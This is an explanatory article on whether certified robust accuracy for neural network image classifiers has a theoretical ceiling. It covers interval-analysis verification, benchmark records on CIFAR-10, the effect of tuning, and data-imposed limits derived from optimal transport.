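# Is there a theoretical upper bound on certified robust accuracy?

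## What is certified robust accuracy, and what would a ceiling on it be?

Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier, usually a neural network, labels correctly and for which a computer program has proved that no change below a stated size can alter the label. The measure grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often photographs, deliberately altered to make a network answer wrongly, but too slightly for a person to notice. An attack program can search for adversarial examples but may miss some, so ruling them out requires a proof.

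Certified robust accuracy has stayed well below ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, good networks label more than 95% of images correctly. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a best certified score of 62.84% for 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017, and even that covers only very small changes to an image. This persistent gap makes people suspect a mathematical limit, but "limit" could mean several different things here, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

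### Classifiers, perturbations and verifiers

A classifier is a function h that assigns each input x one label from a finite list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and picking the class with the highest score. With two classes, it can instead compute a single number whose sign gives the label.

Defining a small change requires a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change that the classifier must withstand. The inputs within ε of x form the perturbation ball around x. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every colour value of every pixel can change by up to ε independently, and the ball is shaped like a box. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its ball is round. Typical ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step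 on the brightness scale of a digital image.

A classifier is robust at an input x with label y if it answers y everywhere in the ball. Since x lies in its own ball, robustness at x includes being right about x. Robust accuracy is then

R(h) = the probability, over labelled inputs (x, y), that h(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This number depends only on the classifier, the data and the radius, not on whether anyone can prove robustness. Zhang and Sun also use a stricter definition, which requires every neighbour of x to receive its own true label rather than the label of x. They note that published certification scores use the looser definition above.

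The ball contains too many points to test one by one, so proving robustness requires a verifier, a program that takes the network, the input and the radius and either certifies the input or returns no certificate. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it also proves every true one. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled inputs that a given sound verifier certifies, so it depends on both the network and the verifier. It can never exceed robust accuracy. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the share of inputs that survive an attack is at least as large as robust accuracy. For a big network, robust accuracy usually lies somewhere between these two shares, and its exact value is unknown.

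With a complete verifier and unlimited time, certified accuracy would equal robust accuracy. But exact verification of ordinary networks is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with network size in the worst case. When the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) appeared, exact methods had reached networks of around a hundred thousand neurons, which was small for the field even then. Much of the work on larger networks has therefore relied on incomplete verifiers, which are fast and sound but fail to prove some true claims.

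Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. A proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded numbers a computer uses to run the network. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) avoids this mismatch by defining interval analysis, the verifier explained in the next few paragraphs, directly on floating-point operations.

### Interval analysis by hand

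Interval analysis is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a method for proving facts about programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Abstract interpretation replaces the infinite set of possible inputs with a simple shape that contains it, then pushes the shape through the program one step at a time so that it always contains every value the program could produce. The family of permitted shapes is called the abstract domain. Interval analysis uses boxes, which keep only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the neural network literature, it is also called interval bound propagation (IBP).

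The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying an interval by a number multiplies both ends, and a negative number also swaps them. Most networks in this literature use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. If the interval for the final output lies entirely on the correct side of zero, the input is certified.

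A network with five neurons is enough to see this go wrong. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give a recipe for building a robust network with one hidden layer for any finite set of labelled points on a line. Take the inputs −2, 0 and 2, with the labels negative, positive and negative. The recipe then simplifies to

f(y) = −½·ReLU(y + 4) + 1½·ReLU(y + 2) − 2·ReLU(y) + 1½·ReLU(y − 2) − ½·ReLU(y − 4).

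Between −2 and 2 this function equals 1 − |y|. It is positive between −1 and 1, and negative from there out to −3 and 3. So the network is robust at all three inputs for every radius below 1. No classifier could do better, because neighboring inputs are only 2 apart.

Now set ε = 0.3 and run the intervals around the input 0, so that y ranges over [−0.3, 0.3]. The term with y + 4 lies in [−2.15, −1.85], the term with y + 2 in [2.55, 3.45], and the term with y alone in [−0.6, 0]. The last two neurons stay at zero. Adding the lower ends gives −0.2 and adding the upper ends gives 1.6. The true range of the output is [0.7, 1], safely positive, but the computed interval dips below zero and the proof fails. The same calculation for all three inputs gives:

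| Input | Correct sign | True output range at ε = 0.3 | Interval bounds | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | negative | [−1, −0.7] | [−1.15, −0.4] | yes |
| 0 | positive | [0.7, 1] | [−0.2, 1.6] | no |
| 2 | negative | [−1, −0.7] | [−2.2, 0.65] | no |

On this miniature data set the network has a robust accuracy of 100% and a certified robust accuracy of 33%.

The sum for the input 0 shows why. The lower bound of −0.2 requires the neurons with y + 4 and with y to take their largest values, which happens at y = 0.3, and the neuron with y + 2 to take its smallest, which happens at y = −0.3, but no single y does both. The neurons all depend on the same input and rise and fall together, but a box contains only each neuron's range, so the analysis allows for combinations that never occur. The simplest example is x − x, which is always zero. For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis computes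 [0, 1] minus [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1]. Mirman and colleagues trace the loss to the step where a network copies a value for use in two places. The possible pairs (x, x) form a line segment, but the smallest box around that segment is a full square.

The slack also accumulates, because each active neuron adds some width to the interval. The function f is symmetric about 0, but all five neurons switch on as the input increases, so more of them are active at 2 than at −2. Intervals therefore certify the input −2 up to a radius of 1/2, 0 up to 1/4, and 2 only up to 2/11, or about 0.18.

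Richer shapes fix part of this problem. A zonotope, for example, describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, so the terms in x − x cancel to exactly zero.

Changing the network can also raise the score. Consider g(y) = 1 − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which has two neurons and agrees with f everywhere between −2 and 2. At ε = 0.3, interval analysis gives output bounds of [0.4, 1] around the input 0 and [−1.3, −0.7] around both 2 and −2. All three inputs are now certified, so the score rises from 33% to 100% with the same data, radius and verifier. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar example with two networks that compute the same ramp, falling from 1 to 0. Interval analysis bounds the output of one by [0, 1.5] and that of the other by exactly [0, 1]. A low certified score may therefore reflect how the network was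 built rather than the task, so a ceiling has to be a maximum over networks.

The analysis of the two-neuron network is still inexact, since its bounds around 0 are [0.4, 1] while the true range is [0.7, 1]. It nevertheless certifies the input, because certification only needs the lower bound to stay above zero. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call an analysis precise when its output bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box. This is a much stronger requirement than certifying a set of inputs at one radius, so a proof that no network can meet it does not by itself imply any loss of certified accuracy.

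### The open question

Zhang and Sun write that the existence of a theoretical upper bound on certified robust accuracy "remains an open problem", despite "attempts to explore it using the limit of certain abstraction domains". For these attempts, they cite the work of Mirman and colleagues on interval analysis. Zhang and Sun wanted to find out whether certified robust accuracy is low because of insufficient optimisation or because of a fundamental bound.

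Researchers have asked different versions of this question for several years. In 2019, Baader and colleagues asked whether certified training could ever succeed or whether there was "a fundamental limit". Two years later, Mirman and colleagues asked whether there are networks that interval analysis can prove correct. The paper on expressivity under convex relaxations widened this to verifiers that replace a network's exact input-output relation with a larger convex set, and asked which functions such verifiers can analyze without losing precision. These questions are about verifiers and networks, while Zhang and Sun base their answer on the data.

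Certified robust accuracy trivially has an upper bound, since no score can exceed 100%. A slightly tighter bound is the best possible ordinary accuracy, because an input counts towards certified robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly. That best accuracy is 100% minus the Bayes error (the error that even an ideal classifier makes because some inputs have uncertain labels). There is also a trivial lower bound on the best achievable score. A network that labels every input "cat" never changes its prediction, so it is easy to certify at any radius, and with ten equally common classes it scores 10%.

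What one wants to know is where the loss occurs. For a fixed data distribution, radius and sound verifier, the candidates line up as follows:

certified accuracy that a training method reaches
≤ best certified accuracy for that network size and verifier
≤ best certifiable accuracy (any network, same verifier)
≤ best robust accuracy (any classifier, proof or no proof)
≤ 100%.

Most of these inequalities hold because each line allows more candidates than the line above it. The step from best certifiable to best robust accuracy also requires the verifier to be sound, meaning that every input it certifies is robust.

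A shortfall at the top of the chain means that training has missed a better network of the same size. Certified training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, or an approximation to that bound, and it can miss good networks that exist. If the best network of the chosen size is poor, the remedy is a larger one. A gap between the best certifiable accuracy and the best robust accuracy would mean that robust classifiers exist but the verifier can't certify any network that does as well. Baader and colleagues argued in 2019 that interval analysis leaves no such gap in principle, so a failure to find an accurate and certifiable network must come from the network's capacity or the optimiser. All of these losses might be reduced by training differently, building a larger network or switching verifiers.

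No choice of proof method, network or training can avoid a loss in best robust accuracy, and that loss lowers every quantity listed above it. The three points on the number line show how it arises. At ε = 1, the balls around 0 and 2 share the point 1, which no classifier can label both positive and negative. The same conflict occurs at −1. The best classifier answers "negative" everywhere and misclassifies the input 0, so the ceiling on robust accuracy falls to 67%, from 100% at smaller radii.

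These ceilings apply to the whole distribution the data come from, while a published score is measured on a finite test set. Zhang and Sun point out that a few samples can produce a very high or very low score by chance, and they compare their bounds with the values that scores approach as the sample grows. A single test result slightly above a claimed ceiling would therefore not refute it, but a score clearly above it on a large test set would.

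The question is then which of these quantities falls below 100%, and by how much. On present evidence, the data can impose a ceiling, because no classifier can be fully robust where inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other. The size of this effect on image benchmarks is disputed, including Zhang and Sun's figure of 67.49% for CIFAR-10. The impossibility theorems about abstract interpretation concern exactness, or success at every radius at once. Mirman and colleagues prove, for instance, that no ReLU network allows intervals to certify the inputs −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1. No such theorem has yet shown that, at a fixed radius, the certified accuracy of networks of unrestricted size and depth must stay below the best robust accuracy.

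## How high is certified accuracy today, and is it still rising?

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is about 65% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 42% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 82% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Progress has nearly stopped at ℓ∞ 8/255 and slowed at ℓ∞ 2/255, while ℓ2 accuracy is still rising by about three points a year.

These scores are for different tasks, each of which allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. The ℓ∞ task allows all of them to change by 2/255, for a total Euclidean length of about 111/255, roughly three times the ℓ2 task's limit of 36/255. But the ℓ2 task allows a single colour value to change by 36/255, which is 18 times the ℓ∞ limit. Progress can therefore be measured only by comparing scores at the same norm and radius.

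### The record since 2017

Most of the ℓ∞ scores come from ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. Interval training (IBP) minimises a loss computed from those bounds, and CROWN-IBP tightens them with a linear relaxation. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the worst input that an attack finds, and MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with the loss on an attacked input. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) lists the published scores of these methods beside those from its own reruns.

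Two newer methods also train the certified network to imitate a teacher, which is a network trained to resist attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT.

SortNet and all the ℓ2 entries are Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares five years of ℓ2 results. Some entries also train on artificial images, as *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) did in both norms. The table lists representative methods, not every record holder.

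| Norm and radius | Year | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2017 | earliest score listed | – | 53.89 | Zhang and Sun |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2021 | IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2022 | SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2023 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | Mao and colleagues |
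| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2024 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.82 | 64.41 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.59 | 64.43 | De Palma |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 | 33.38 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2021 | IBP | 48.94 | 34.97 | Mao and colleagues |
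| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2022 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2023 | SABR | 52.38 | 35.13 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2023 | best with generated images | – | 41.78 | *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2024 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 | 35.44 | Mao and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 55.18 | 35.05 | De Palma |
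| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 | Melis and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2021 | Cayley Large | 74.6 | 61.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2022 | CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2023 | SLL X-Large | 73.3 | 64.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2023 | best with generated images | – | 69.05 | *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* |
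| ℓ2 36/255 | 2024 | LiResNet | 81.0 | 69.8 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2025 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2025 | BRONet, generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2026 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | Hu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 2026 | LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | Hu and colleagues |

At ℓ∞ 2/255, certified accuracy appears to have risen ten points in the two years from IBP to SABR. Part of that gain probably came earlier, since De Palma credits a 2020 method by Balunović and Vechev with good performance at small radii. Certified accuracy rose only 2.2 points in the three years after SABR.

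At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks rose by less than one point between 2021 and 2026. That gain is hard to distinguish from sampling noise, because a score near 35% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point. SortNet, from 2022, is still well ahead of every ReLU network at this radius.

By contrast, ℓ2 scores for networks trained without generated images rose from 64.8% to 73.2% between 2023 and 2026. But this rise also depends on the radius. At ℓ2 108/255, three times the radius used for those scores, a 2022 network called AOL certifies 49.0% of images, while the best LipNeXt trained without generated images certifies 45.9%.

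Certified accuracy is lower on harder data sets and still rising. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the best published ReLU score at ℓ∞ 1/255 rose from 26.09% in 2024 to 28.19% in 2026. On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report 41.2% at ℓ2 36/255 for a network with two billion parameters, compared with 35.0% for the much smaller LiResNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the larger network scores 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%.

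### How much of the progress was tuning

Published scores come from different code, training schedules and verifiers. Mao and colleagues rebuilt the main ℓ∞ methods in one library, used each to train the same seven-layer network, and checked the results with the same verifier. They also searched for better regularisation settings and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each batch of images.

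Plain IBP improved by 3.1 points at ℓ∞ 2/255 from this treatment alone. That is more than all the new ReLU methods since SABR have added. Subtracting IBP's score from the best score in each setting gives the lead that newer methods had before and after equal tuning:

| Benchmark (ℓ∞) | Published lead over IBP | Lead after equal tuning | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points | 19% |
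| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 72% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points | 4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points | 71% |

After equal tuning, most of the apparent progress at small radii remained, but most of the already small progress at large radii disappeared. The ranking of methods could change even at small radii. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's published score was 2.5 points higher than CROWN-IBP's, but CROWN-IBP led by 1.2 points when both were tuned equally.

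Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) had already found in *Adaptive Certified Training* that a tuned IBP roughly matched SABR. But their comparison favoured IBP, because they verified both methods with plain intervals and SABR was designed for stronger verifiers. They also measured the average certified radius rather than accuracy at one radius.

The newest gains need similar caution. De Palma trained each network six times and found that CC-Dist brought a clear improvement at 2/255, from 63.51% to 64.43%, but no clear improvement at 8/255, where the confidence intervals overlap. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup, it scored 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's result. They say the main remaining difference is the teacher, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. At 8/255, their own method scored 35.84% in one table and 35.60% in another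 with the same settings, a difference about as large as the improvement they claim.

### Certificates from below, attacks from above

A network's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, a lower bound, and its measured accuracy under attack, an upper bound. Maleki and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Cascading Robustness Verification* with a small MNIST network. On the same network, one verifier certified 14% of the inputs, another 22%, and the two in sequence 36%, while the upper bound was 48%. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore between 36% and 48%.

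Tighter verifiers can only narrow this range. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding constraints to a relaxation, with everything else fixed, never lowers the number of inputs it certifies.

For networks trained only against attacks, the range can be almost useless. De Palma's teacher for ℓ∞ 2/255 withstands attacks on 73.26% of CIFAR-10 test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500, given up to ten minutes per image. The low certified figure reflects what the verifier could prove in the time allowed and does not show that the teacher is fragile.

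Attack-tested scores usually come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best score is about 74%, from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still describes as the state of the art. Stronger attacks could still lower that score. The leaderboard's accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. The 98 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from this leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, so the attack-tested record may have stalled too, unless people have stopped submitting networks.

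The 74% score and the 42% certified record belong to different networks, so the gap between them does not measure the weakness of verifiers. AD-CERT allows a fairer comparison because it has both scores for the same network. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the verifier certifies 35.84% of images and AutoAttack fails on 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points for this network. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, the same seven-layer architecture reaches an attack-tested score of 42.48% when trained only against attacks. Most of the remaining gap to 74% therefore has to do with network size, training data and training method. A better verifier could add more at 2/255, where AD-CERT's certified score is 65.08% and its attack-tested score is 68.39%.

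The certified record shows that the best achievable robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 is at least about 42%, up to sampling error. The 74% figure doesn't limit what other classifiers can achieve, because it measures only one network's accuracy under attack.

### What generated images change

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and certified networks often do much better on those than on new ones. In 2023, *Raising the Bar* added images generated by a diffusion model and improved certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points. The networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained the most. Adding one million images closed most of that gap, as did adding five or ten million.

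Generated images helped more in the later ℓ2 results, especially at larger radii. Adding them to the training data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Without them, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. The extra data removed this apparent peak in accuracy with network size.

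LipNeXt uses a set of generated images prepared for *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images, but the researchers then used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other photographs to score its output, and discarded the worst 20%. The set therefore reflects some information from outside CIFAR-10, so scores with and without generated images are not quite comparable.

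It is unclear how far more training data can raise certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which every doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points. Four more doublings at that rate would take LipNeXt's certified accuracy from 81.7% to above 100%, so the gain per doubling must eventually shrink.

### Has the curve flattened?

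Certified accuracy has levelled off for ReLU networks at ℓ∞ 8/255. It has flattened considerably at ℓ∞ 2/255, but not at ℓ2 36/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations" at ℓ∞ 8/255, since Lipschitz networks do so much better there. This is a reasonable guess, but the lead held by SortNet, a Lipschitz network, shows only that the limit, if it exists, is specific to one family of networks or to how people train them. At ℓ∞ 2/255, SortNet is eight points behind AD-CERT.

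A plateau is weak evidence for a mathematical limit because every published score is only a lower bound on what is possible. The ℓ∞ results also come from a narrow search, since IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT all use interval bounds in training and their standard comparisons use the same small seven-layer network. With so little variation, progress can stall well below any limit. *CTBENCH*, for example, improved plain IBP by three points at 2/255 through tuning, a gain that had been available for years.

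The best hint in the other direction is that certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six training methods on 10,000 MNIST images at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. All six networks failed on 452 of the images, whereas almost none would be shared failures if the networks failed independently. Even choosing the best network for each image would therefore give a certified accuracy of only 95.5%. Some of these digits may be impossible to classify robustly at that radius, or they may just be hard for networks trained with interval bounds, as all six were. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures and data sets, which makes the images a more plausible cause but doesn't prove that any of them is impossible to classify robustly.

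## Does the data itself limit how robust any classifier can be?

The data limits robust accuracy whenever inputs of different classes can lie within 2ε of each other. We could calculate this limit if we knew the exact distribution of the data, but nobody knows it for photographs. Researchers have instead calculated the limit on benchmark images, where it is 100% or very close to it at the usual radii. But a finite set of images can be perfectly separated even when the classes they were drawn from overlap. Tests with human viewers suggest that changes within ℓ∞ 8/255 can make some CIFAR-10 images stop looking like their original class, though probably too few to explain today's scores.

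### The ceiling for two bell curves

Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred at +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The curves overlap slightly, so a few labels are uncertain.

Without perturbations, the best classifier answers "positive" above zero and "negative" below. It is right with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If an attacker can move each input by up to ε, a positive input is safe only if it lies above ε, and a negative one only if it lies below −ε. The robust accuracy of this classifier is therefore

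Φ((1 − ε)/0.5).

No other classifier can do better at any ε up to 1. An attacker can shift every positive input down by ε and every negative input up by ε, which leaves two bell curves centred at 1 − ε and −(1 − ε). The best way to separate them is to split them at zero, which gives the same formula. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove the general version for Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions.

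| Radius ε | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 93.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 69.1% |
| 1 or more | 50% |

At ε = 1, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, so no classifier beats one that always gives the same answer. Beyond that radius, splitting at zero does worse than a constant answer, and at ε = 1.5 it scores 16%.

Small perturbations can do more damage when each input has many measurements. In one example, an input has 101 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first has a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other hundred have means of only +0.2 or −0.2. The weak measurements are informative when combined, and the best ordinary accuracy is 98.7%. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the measurements at once by up to ε. By the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, the ceiling on robust accuracy falls to 91.1% at ε = 0.1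 and to 78.8% at ε = 0.2, where the attacker can remove all class information from the weak measurements.

The best classifier at ε = 0.2 ignores those hundred measurements, so its accuracy on unperturbed inputs is only 84.1%. That is almost 15 points lower than a classifier could reach if it didn't have to be robust, and no training method could avoid the loss.

### Matching the inputs that conflict

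The same reasoning works for any two classes. Two inputs of different classes conflict when they lie at most 2ε apart, like the points 0 and 2 on the number line at ε = 1, because no classifier can be robustly correct on both. To find the lowest possible error, we pair as much of one class as possible with inputs of the other class that lie within 2ε, using each input only once.

If the classes are equally common and m is the largest share of each that can be paired in this way, then

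best robust accuracy = 1 − m/2.

A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one input from each pair, so it fails on at least half of the paired inputs. For the bell curves at ε = 0.25, m is 13.4%. Half of that is 6.7%, which again limits robust accuracy to 93.3%.

This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving one pile of earth into the shape of another with as little work as possible. Here moving an input takes no work if it travels at most 2ε and 1 unit of work otherwise, and the least total work is 1 − m. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier attains the bound. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of nearly the same result.

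A finite example shows why the bound is attainable. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, five cats and five dogs, with exactly two conflicting cat–dog pairs that share no input. A classifier must give up at least one input from each pair, so its robust accuracy is at most 80%. It can reach 80% by giving up exactly one from each pair. No remaining balls of different classes then overlap, so the classifier can answer "cat" throughout every remaining cat's ball and "dog" throughout every remaining dog's ball.

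The loss depends on the largest number of conflicting pairs one can pick without using any input twice. If one cat conflicts with four different dogs, there are four conflicting pairs, but only one can be picked because they all share the cat. Giving up that cat resolves all four conflicts, and the ceiling is 90%. For two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory guarantees that this largest number of pairs equals the smallest number of inputs one has to give up.

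A ceiling can also exist when every label is certain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign. Ordinary accuracy can reach 100%, but at ε = 0.1 an attacker can push any input between −0.1 and 0.1 across the boundary. No classifier can exceed 90% robust accuracy, because the attacker can move each input between −0.2 and 0 to the same point as the input 0.2 above it, and the two have different labels. So the Bayes error, which is zero here, does not alone determine the ceiling on robust accuracy.

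This ceiling depends on the definition of robustness. Pydi and Jog point out that the true labelling rule makes no errors at any radius if each neighbour must receive its own true label. Certified accuracy instead counts a point as correct only if all its neighbours receive that point's label, so part of the loss may come from requiring wrong labels near a boundary.

### More than two classes

With ten classes, considering pairs is no longer enough, because the balls of three or more inputs from different classes may all share a point. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore list every group of inputs from different classes whose balls have a common point. Let q be the probability that a classifier gets a given input right under the worst perturbation. The q values in each group can add up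 to at most 1, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 at the common point. Maximising the average q under these constraints is a linear programme, a type of problem for which standard software exists.

The probabilities matter because this calculation allows classifiers to answer at random. Suppose three equally likely inputs belong to three different classes, and every two of their balls overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier that flips a coin between the two possible labels in each overlap gets each input right with probability 1/2 under the worst perturbation. A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one of the three inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. If all three balls do share a point, the limit is 1/3 for both kinds of classifier.

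With two classes, randomised classifiers never outperform the best deterministic ones. With more than two classes, the linear programme gives a valid upper bound for ordinary deterministic networks, but the bound may be higher than any such network can achieve, and computing the exact deterministic bound is NP-hard.

Also in 2023, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim independently developed a multi-class theory by extending optimal transport to more than two distributions. Dai and colleagues describe it as more general than their own because it also covers continuous distributions, but note that its numerical results are approximate.

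### What the benchmark images allow

For CIFAR-10, these calculations place almost no limit on robust accuracy. Pydi and Jog computed the ceiling for classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in the usual numbering and look much alike. The ceiling stayed at 100% up to an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255, so no cat photograph in their data lies within 80/255 of a dog photograph. At the standard radius of 8/255, two photographs would conflict only if they were within 16/255 of each other.

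Bhagoji and colleagues compared two classes from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), using 2,000 training images per class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ceiling on robust accuracy was nearly always 100% until ε reached 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At that radius an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the two classes apart.

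Dai and colleagues extended the comparison to all ten classes and the full training sets, using ℓ2 perturbations. They couldn't solve the complete linear programme, so they computed a lower and an upper bound on the smallest possible error. The two bounds were nearly equal at the radii used in practice. Including larger groups of overlapping balls made little difference. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, adding 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four left the lower bound unchanged.

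They then set these results beside the best certified networks on a leaderboard of the time:

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Best certified accuracy in 2023 comparison | Ceiling on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 73% | 100% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 20% | 100% |

The smallest CIFAR-10 radius in this table is about seven times 36/255, the radius at which most ℓ2 scores are reported. If the ceiling is still 100% at the larger radius, conflicts between the training images cannot explain any of the shortfall at 36/255.

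Direct measurements of distance support the same conclusion. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a subset of ImageNet. In all four, the separation was more than twice the usual attack radius ε, both within the training set and between test and training images. The paper makes an exception for "a handful of highly noisy examples". *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) cites these measurements and adds that the separation was several times the standard radius.

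Given such a separation, a nearest-neighbor classifier is perfectly robust on the measured images. It stores all of them with their labels and gives every new input the label of the nearest stored image. If x is more than 2ε from every image of another class, any point within ε of x is closer to x than to those images, so it receives x's label.

However, this classifier has already stored the correct labels for the images it classifies. For a test image it hasn't stored, the nearest stored image may belong to the wrong class, even when the nearest images from the right and wrong classes are both far away. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* calls this misalignment and treats it as a separate problem from separation. To handle such images well, a classifier has to learn something about the classes. How much data and network capacity that takes is a different question from whether the classes conflict.

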